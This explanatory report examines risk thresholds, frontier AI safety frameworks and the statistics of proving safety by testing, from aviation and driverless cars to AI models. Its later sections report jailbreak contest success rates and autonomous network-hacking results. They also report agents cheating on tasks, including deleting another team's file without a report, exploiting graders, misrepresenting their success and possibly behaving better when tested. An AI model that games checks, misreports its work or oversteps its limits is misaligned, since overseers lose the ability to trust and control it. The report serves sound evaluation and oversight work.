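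The case for letting companies write the criteria is that they know most about their models and that a detailed rule could be obsolete within months. Companies must also defend their choices to the EU's AI Office in a report, sent before release, that justifies accepting the risk and describes when that justification would no longer hold. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the office can still object.

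But a company has a commercial interest in choosing criteria that its next model will meet. An aviation regulator can reject a design because its estimated failure rate is above one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Office has no such figure, so it would have to argue that the company's own reasoning is inadequate.

### Why developers use capability thresholds

A capability threshold might be a model's ability to guide someone with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a model has reached it, the company must apply stronger safeguards or stop. Developers can run such tests before release, but to estimate the probability of an attack, they would also have to know how many people want to carry one out, whether those people could obtain the materials, and how likely the police would be to catch them.

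In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk thresholds refer directly to harm, but harder to evaluate reliably. They wanted risk thresholds to play a larger part if risk estimates improved, and thought regulators should ultimately set them.

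Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds mainly show that a harm is possible, and often leave out the circumstances that make it likely. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt an attack. The expected number of attackers is 0.001 if the developer gives access to only 1,000 people, but 50 if 50 million people download the model, even though its capabilities are the same in both cases.

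Capability thresholds also work poorly for some harms. A weak model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a strong one, so that risk does not begin at any particular level of capability.

The thresholds work best for ruling out danger. If good tests show that a model is far from able to help with a weapon, the developer does not need to know how many people would want that help. Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer has to decide whether its safeguards are strong enough, which depends on how many people will try to defeat them and how often they will succeed.

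Companies also apply the thresholds differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that their frameworks vary in testing frequency and in the margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some provide for deleting a dangerous model, while others provide only for pausing its development.

### How the companies' frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study by the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these frameworks. It scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governance.

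Each criterion is scored from 0 to 100 per cent. A company receives 0 if its framework does not mention the subject, 10 for a bare mention, 50 for a structured but incomplete approach, and 100 for an exemplary one. A commitment worded as "we will" scores higher than one worded as "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
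|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |

The median overall score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent overall, but only 39 per cent on risk analysis and evaluation. Companies may lack good methods to copy in that area.

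No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI and OpenAI described severity but gave no probability. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the highest tolerable success rate for attempts to bypass them.

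Some thresholds also became vaguer over time. An early Google DeepMind framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerously fast AI research, but the next version referred only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

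The law may encourage this vagueness. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, so it can reduce its risk of fines by promising less.

The scores have several weaknesses. They measure what companies wrote, and the companies' practice may be better or worse. A precise threshold would earn a high score even if it were far too lenient. The criteria come from an earlier proposal by one of the study's co-authors and colleagues, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's score is out of date, because in February 2026 the company published a new version of its framework that dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. The finding that stated probabilities are absent depends much less on the scorers' judgement, since anyone can check the documents.

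### Marginal risk

A company can estimate a model's marginal risk, the amount it adds to some baseline, instead of its total risk. The baseline might be what people can do without AI, the company's previous model, or the models that rivals already offer.

There is a reasonable argument for judging a new model's risk by comparison with rival models. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding the model prevents little harm and may send customers to a less careful company. The Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar clauses. Meta's threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a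 threat, so a second model with the same dangerous ability might not meet it.

Judging each new model against the current level of risk is a problem because each release can raise that level. Suppose the models on the market create a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, and every developer may release a model that raises the current level by up to 10 per cent. If each release adds the full 10 per cent, the first raises the risk to 1.1 in 1,000 and the second to 1.21 in 1,000. After 24 releases, the risk is almost 1 in 100, about ten times the original level, even though every model passed. If the developers had kept the original level as their baseline, the second release would have failed.

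Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. The French railway rule avoids it by allowing no increase in overall risk. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas a new AI model often operates alongside its rivals.

This matters most for harms that a model might cause without a malicious user. A criminal who already has one capable model may gain little from a second. But the existence of other models does not make a new one less likely to escape its developer's control. If each of ten models had an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one would escape would be nearly 10 per cent.

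The EU code's security duties, which aim to prevent theft, do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download. A thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But the exemption covers more models whenever someone releases a more capable model for download, even if releasing it was a mistake.

A fixed baseline would stop the gradual rise, and a cap on total risk would limit it directly. But an industry-wide cap would require a regulator or an agreement among developers, because no single company can enforce one.

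### Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

Proposals for a numerical limit often specify its form but not the numbers. Koessler and colleagues gave the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage. The EU code's examples include a similar template, which pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros.

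Figures from other industries show what a complete limit might look like. If the British limit for large nuclear accidents applied to xAI's threshold, the annual chance of misuse killing more than 100 people would have to stay below 1 in 100,000. If 20 models shared that allowance equally, the limit for each would be 1 in 2 million a year.

The main objection is that nobody can measure such small probabilities for AI. There is no accident record for an AI system escaping human control, and attackers adapt to defences.

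Researchers have begun to estimate risk by dividing a scenario, such as a ransomware attack on a small business, into steps. They estimate how often attackers succeed at each step without AI, use test results to judge how much a model would help, and combine the estimates. Ziosi and colleagues report that researchers have applied this method to nine cybersecurity risks, but warn that the lack of historical data makes rare, severe events harder to model.

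Errors also multiply. If an estimate is the product of three probabilities, and each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 27.

Even such a rough estimate can settle some cases. If the estimated annual risk is 1 in 1,000, the true figure could be as low as 1 in 27,000. That is still above a limit of 1 in 100,000, so the model fails. But if the estimate is 1 in 200,000, the true figure could be on either side of the limit, and the outcome would depend on who bears the burden of proof.

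## How much risk a given number of tests can rule out

The most direct evidence that a product meets a numerical limit is a long run of tests without a failure. Showing that something fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 uses without a failure, and a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many. Testing is therefore a good way to check for common failures, but it is impractical for the rarest. Driverless cars fall in between, as the taxi company Waymo now has enough miles to show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, but not enough to show the same for deaths.

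### The 3/n rule

Suppose a program for reading chest X-rays has a probability p of making a dangerous error on each scan. The probability that it reads n scans without such an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 100, the program has a 37 per cent chance of reading 100 scans without a dangerous error, but only a 5 per cent chance of doing so for 300. A tester who sees no dangerous errors in 300 scans can therefore be fairly confident that p is below 1 in 100.

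The general rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p:

1. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
2. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p.
3. Therefore n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

After n tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the product's failure rate is below 3/n. This means that a product with a failure rate at or above that limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing all n tests, not that this product has a 95 per cent chance of being safe enough. If 20 companies each submitted a product exactly at the limit, one would pass on average.

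The test can also reject good products. A product ten times safer than the limit still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once during the run. A regulator can allow for this by tolerating a few failures, but the bound then rises to about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use, that the product doesn't change, and that the tester notices every failure. Even then, the bound can be weak for a heavily used product. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answer to 10,000 representative requests, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that would allow up to 30,000 dangerous answers a day.

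Showing by testing that a failure meets aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take three billion hours without that failure, or about 340,000 years. Even a fleet that flew 90 million hours without it would show only that the rate was below about 1 in 30 million per hour.

### Repairs and backups

Engineers have long looked for ways to rule out the same risk with fewer tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, working at a NASA research centre, examined the main approaches and concluded that none of them worked.

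One possible way to shorten testing is to run many copies of a system at once. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

Another approach is to extrapolate from repairs. Programmers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and start again, then use a "reliability growth model" to project how fast the failure rate will fall. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair, 11 per cent after the second and 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the last bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about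 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The most promising candidate is backup software. Separate teams write three versions of a program from the same specification, and the system follows the majority. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion runs, so the system will fail about once every 90 million hours. But if they always fail on the same inputs, the system will fail as often as a single version, about once every 280 hours.

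It is reasonable to assume that hardware failures are independent, because a part wearing out in one unit does not make the same part wear out in another. Programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people may make mistakes on the same difficult case. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which programmers wrote 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

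Testing cannot confirm that the versions of a very reliable system fail independently. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independent versions should fail together about once in several billion hours. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers might then conclude that the versions were independent when the system was hundreds of times more dangerous than they thought.

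Backups may still make a system much safer, and we can estimate their benefit more conservatively. Burns and Littlewood's *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* considers a pair of channels without measuring how their failures depend on each other. It builds on an approach in which one channel is complex but well tested, and the other is so simple that it may contain no faults. If the complex channel fails once in 10,000 uses, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the simple one has any fault, the probability that both fail on a given use is at most 1 in 10 million.

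This might suit an AI system with a simple emergency brake. But the 1 in 1,000 figure comes from analysis and judgement rather than testing, and it would be very hard to justify for a learned component whose developers cannot inspect its reasoning.

### Even odds

A regulator may also want to know how likely a system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimated this using Bayesian statistics, which combine a starting belief with new evidence, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that if someone starts with almost no idea of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure, the system has about an even chance of surviving another t hours.

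The result follows from treating all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving a further s hours is t / (t + s), which is one-half when s equals t. A system that has run for a year without failing has a 9 per cent chance of lasting another ten years. To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting one more year, it would need to have run for 99 years without failing.

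The exact odds depend on how one represents ignorance of the failure rate before testing. Another standard choice gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance of surviving another t hours to 71 per cent. On either assumption, a clean record is weak evidence of reliability over much longer periods. Anyone who is confident after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will run for a million hours without failure is relying mostly on something other than the tests, such as trust in the design.

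*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability. The recommendation still makes sense because testing can show that a system is too dangerous to use. For example, three failures in 1,000 hours would be ample reason to reject a flight-control program.

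### How far a driverless car must drive

Driverless cars need to meet a much less demanding standard than aircraft components if they only have to match human drivers. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The 3/n rule gives 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

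This figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to estimate the rate to within 20 per cent, and to have an 80 per cent chance of proving an improvement if the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

| Miles needed to show that the cars are | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
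| No worse than human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| At a given rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The injury figures are about 70 times smaller than those for deaths because injuries are about 70 times more common. Smaller improvements also take more miles to prove. Proving a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles, while proving an 80 per cent reduction would take about 580 million.

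Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release, and recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators could revise as evidence came in. The calculation treats the car and its surroundings as unchanging, although developers update the software constantly. Jones (2025), in a message in an online discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Lorenzo Strigini's answer that the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. Developers who dispute it therefore need other evidence.

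### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals by treating crashes as independent random events. Applying this approach to the approximate crash counts implied by Waymo's figures, and taking the human rate as exact, gives these results:

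| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The comparison could still be biased. For example, police records miss many human crashes, and Waymo has to estimate how many. But the estimated human injury rate would have to be more than five times the true rate for Waymo to have no advantage.

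Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/n rule, this shows only that its rate is below 0.35 per million miles, a limit higher than the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, so a record of none would not be surprising even if Waymo's cars were no safer.

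An independent study supports the overall finding. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the official descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless technology. To exclude trivial scrapes, they counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that 64 of these involved driverless Waymo cars, over about 50 million miles. Per mile, the Waymo cars had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

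The two analyses disagree more about individual cities. Waymo found its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90 per cent, whereas the institute found its smallest clear reduction there, at 35 per cent. The analyses counted different kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

Neither comparison covers freeways or driving in heavy snow. They also compare Waymo with the average driver rather than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. That difference probably matters little for injuries, because Waymo's rate would still be much lower even if careful drivers had only half as many injury crashes as the average driver. Software updates are a more serious complication because Waymo combines miles from many versions of its software. The combined record applies to the current version only if the updates did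 not make it more dangerous.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human rate. With one fatal crash it would be 1.7, and with two it would be 2.3. The human rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

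Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the official reports between July 2021 and December 2024. Having none in 50 million miles rules out only a fatal crash rate above 6 per 100 million miles, which is more than five times the human average. Serious injuries fell sharply, so deaths probably fell by a similar amount, but this is an inference from one kind of harm to another.

Waymo collected all these miles by operating cars with no human driver on public roads. The record is strong evidence for deciding whether to let the service expand, but it did not exist when regulators first had to decide whether to allow the service.

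### How to manage with fewer tests

Developers can reduce the number of tests they need by bringing in other evidence, but each kind depends on an extra assumption.

A reviewer may have good reasons to trust a system before testing begins, such as a careful design process or the record of a similar product. Conservative Bayesian inference counts this evidence without overstating it. The reviewer states only one or two beliefs about the failure rate, and the calculation then uses the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires the reviewer to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which takes far more detailed knowledge than anyone has.

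Suppose that a reviewer is 90 per cent sure that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate. In the least favourable case, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human one and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above the human one. If H is the human death rate per mile and the car drives n miles without a death, the probability that it is at least as safe as a human driver is:

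0.9 × e^(−nH/10) / (0.9 × e^(−nH/10) + 0.1 × e^(−nH))

A reviewer who starts out 90 per cent sure becomes 95 per cent sure after about 76 million miles, instead of 275 million. One who starts out 50 per cent sure needs about 300 million miles, and one who is 10 per cent sure needs about 520 million. The saving comes entirely from the initial belief, and a company and its critics may disagree about whether 90 per cent is justified.

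Accelerated testing can help when a system can work much faster in a test than in real use. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving one input a day could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 1.3 years of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. The method doesn't help with a flight-control program, which receives ten or more inputs a second in real use. The tester must also be able to check the answers as fast as the system produces them. A hospital could run a million old scans through a diagnostic program, but it would need a correct diagnosis for each scan.

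Testers can also concentrate on dangerous situations. Suppose a child runs in front of a car once in every 100,000 miles. If the car avoids a crash in all of 3,000 realistic trials, its failure rate in this situation is below 1 in 1,000, so it has fewer than one such crash per 100 million miles. Showing the same thing through ordinary driving would take 300 million miles without such a crash. But this holds only if the tester knows how often the situation occurs and has staged it in all its usual forms, and the trials don't measure dangers that nobody thought to stage.

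Simulation can recreate situations that would be too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of a human driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which are too rare for road data to support firm conclusions. But it assumes that the simulator reproduces what the sensors would detect and how other people would react. If wet tram tracks cause errors in the real sensors but not the simulated ones, a billion simulated miles will not reveal the problem. Testers can find such differences only by comparing the simulator with real driving, and rare differences take many real miles to find.

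**Near misses.** Minor crashes and narrow escapes are much more common than deaths, so a tester can measure them sooner. If human drivers have one death for every 100 minor crashes, a car with 50 minor crashes might be expected to cause half a death. This assumes that machines have the same ratio as people, which Waymo's figures give reason to doubt. About 1 in 18 of the injury crashes expected from human drivers would be serious or fatal, compared with roughly 1 in 60 of Waymo's. The human ratio would therefore overstate Waymo's danger, but it could understate the danger of a system that has few minor crashes and an unusual number of deadly ones. For catastrophic misuse of a frontier model, there is no human record from which to take a ratio.

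## Why test results for AI systems can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the product does not change. Applying it to AI systems also requires that users do not look for failures and that testers bring out everything the system can do. These assumptions often do not hold for AI systems. Running more tests does not solve this problem, because it reduces only random error.

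### Situations that the tests leave out

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In late 2025 Texas officials reported that Waymo's driverless cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains that the cars stopped or began to stop, but moved off before the bus had turned off its lights or folded in its stop arm. A car that stopped and then moved off too early would have passed a test that checked only whether it stopped.

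The fault was present from the 20 August 2025 software release until the 5 November release, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. Waymo recalled 3,067 cars, and all of them had the new software by 17 November.

A self-driving car can have an excellent average safety record and still illegally pass stopped school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer, who announced the recall while pointing out that Waymo had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Suppose that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 5,000 miles, wrongly passes one in 100, and injures a child in one of every 1,000 wrongful passes. That would cause one injury per 500 million miles, so Waymo's whole record of 271 million miles would probably contain none. Tests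 in July could miss even the wrongful passes, because the car would meet hardly any school buses.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 cars. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus tickets since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The lack of tickets is encouraging but fairly weak evidence that the update worked, because schools close for the summer and a car gets a ticket only if someone records the violation.

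Adding school buses to the tests does little to reveal other kinds of fault. In July 2026 Waymo filed another recall because its cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The crash comparisons between Waymo and human drivers leave out freeways, so they could not have revealed this fault.

### Users who look for failures

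A chatbot's average failure rate can understate its risk because people who want a dangerous answer do not send requests at random. Even if the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to only one request in a billion, someone who finds wording that works may be able to use it successfully almost every time and can post it online for others. The average is much more informative for a driverless taxi because passengers rarely want it to crash.

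The security startup Gray Swan runs public competitions with cash prizes for getting AI models to break their rules. In a month-long contest run with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in spring 2025, participants succeeded in 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4 per cent (Gray Swan, 2025). *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) gives a similar rate of one violation in every 25 chats, yet participants got every agent to break its rules.

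Success also varied widely between participants in a November 2026 contest, in which 4,508 people attempted 5.7 million attacks on 26 models. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8 per cent of the attacks succeeded. But only 1,179 people had any success, and they averaged 133 successful attacks each. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker can do.

Attacks on the most resistant model succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts, because each refusal gives some information about what to try next.

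An attack's success rate per attempt is still useful if the company can limit the number of attempts. If it closed an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker would have about a 3 per cent chance of success per account against the most resistant model. Opening more accounts would take time and increase the chance of getting caught. This defence does not work for models that people can download and run themselves.

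### Bringing out a model's full ability

When a test finds no dangerous ability, either the model lacks it or the testers failed to bring it out. The effort to bring out a model's abilities, which researchers call "elicitation", matters because the same model can score very differently depending on its tools, its instructions and how much computing power it may use.

A model that can run its code can find and fix mistakes instead of having to get the code right the first time. Instructions may also turn a failed attempt into a successful one, for example by telling the model to make a plan, check each step and try another route if one fails.

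Testers usually limit how much computing a model can use by capping the number of tokens, the word fragments it processes and generates. AISI measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must attack without human help. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. In tests on two ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

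According to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI says its tests may slightly understate what open models can do because it did not tune the models for the evaluations. When a model fails, the tests also cannot show whether it lacked hacking skill or could not keep to a long plan. An attacker might get around a planning problem by dividing the work into shorter tasks.

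Testers can partly check for this by raising the token budget in steps. If the score is still climbing when the tokens run out, they have not found the model's limit. If the score stays flat over a tenfold increase, they can be more confident that they have, although a better prompt or tool might still raise it. It is also hard to know how wide the safety margin in the EU code of practice should be, since tests that missed an ability cannot measure that ability.

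### A new version is a different system

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Designers of earlier ranges had planted a weak route for models to find, but Zero Energy had none. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that one OpenAI model never succeeded, while two later ones succeeded in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

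| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released only in July, had failed all 12 attempts at a test, a tester could have claimed with 95 per cent confidence that its success rate was below 22 per cent. That would have been a fair conclusion about that model under those test conditions, but it could not have been used to predict how its successors would perform. It might not even have held for the same model with a different setup. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

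The change may be so abrupt partly because an attack on a network takes many steps, and failing at one can end the attempt. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 per cent of the time will complete all of them in only 3 per cent of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will do so in 72 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because models can recover from some mistakes, but it shows how a modest improvement can turn almost certain failure into likely success. The change was less abrupt on a set of 226 separate hacking challenges, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

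A model can also change while keeping the same name. A newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, chance could explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

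The Zero Energy result also has limits. Nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, but OpenAI launched the model with tighter safeguards. The test therefore measured the model's capabilities rather than what an ordinary user could get it to do. Both matter to a regulator because safeguards can fail.

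The hard part of testing every new version is building good tests, because the runs themselves are cheap. At the median cost, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would come to about $2,000. AISI expected the Zero Energy test to remain difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time AISI used it, so AISI can no longer use it to tell the strongest models apart.

### What a cheating rate does and does not bound

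An AI agent cheats when it passes a task's checks while violating the task's purpose. In December 2026, Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. It tested them on 25 scenarios in 11 environments and ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

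GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Differences this large are good evidence that some models cheat much more than others on tasks like these.

The figures are much less useful as an upper limit on how often a model will cheat in real work, because each is an average over 25 scenarios. A model could score 0.8 per cent by cheating in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or by cheating in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a customer whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem.

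Repeating the same scenarios does not solve this, because it shows little about how the model would behave on a different task. Even if the 25 scenarios were a random sample of real tasks and a model never cheated in any of them, under the 3/n rule the model could still cheat on up to 12 per cent of tasks. The scenarios are not a random sample, because Gray Swan's researchers write them.

*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, while Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 per cent. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of 8,600 real coding sessions. Real sessions are the best guide to what users will experience, but they exist only after release.

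All these rates also depend on how much of the cheating is detected. AISI used an AI model to review the record of each run, and treats its figures as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. If the reviewer caught only 80 per cent of the runs with cheating, GPT-5.4's true rate would be 17.6 per cent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds loopholes into tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent uses one. This method reliably counts uses of the planted loopholes, but not of any others that the agent finds.

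Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, searched the logs of its own tests and found agents that had obtained the solutions or exploited the grading system. Such checks are not enough if a model can recognise a test and behaves better during it than in ordinary use.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way for a developer who has tested a few thousand requests to estimate what will happen over millions, before any failure occurs. Because a model's choice of words is random, every request has some probability of producing a given harmful answer, even if that answer never appears in the test. The developer can calculate very small probabilities from the ones the model assigns to each successive word.

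The forecast is based on the riskiest requests, not the average one. The highest probability of harm for any request in the test, p, tends to rise as the number of requests grows. Each tenfold increase in requests reduces −ln p by roughly the same proportion.

Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a third. If the trend continues, the forecast is:

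| Number of requests | −ln p | Highest probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 (measured) | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |

The developer would probably have seen no harmful answers in the test. But among a million requests, the developer could expect at least one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 60 times it is sent.

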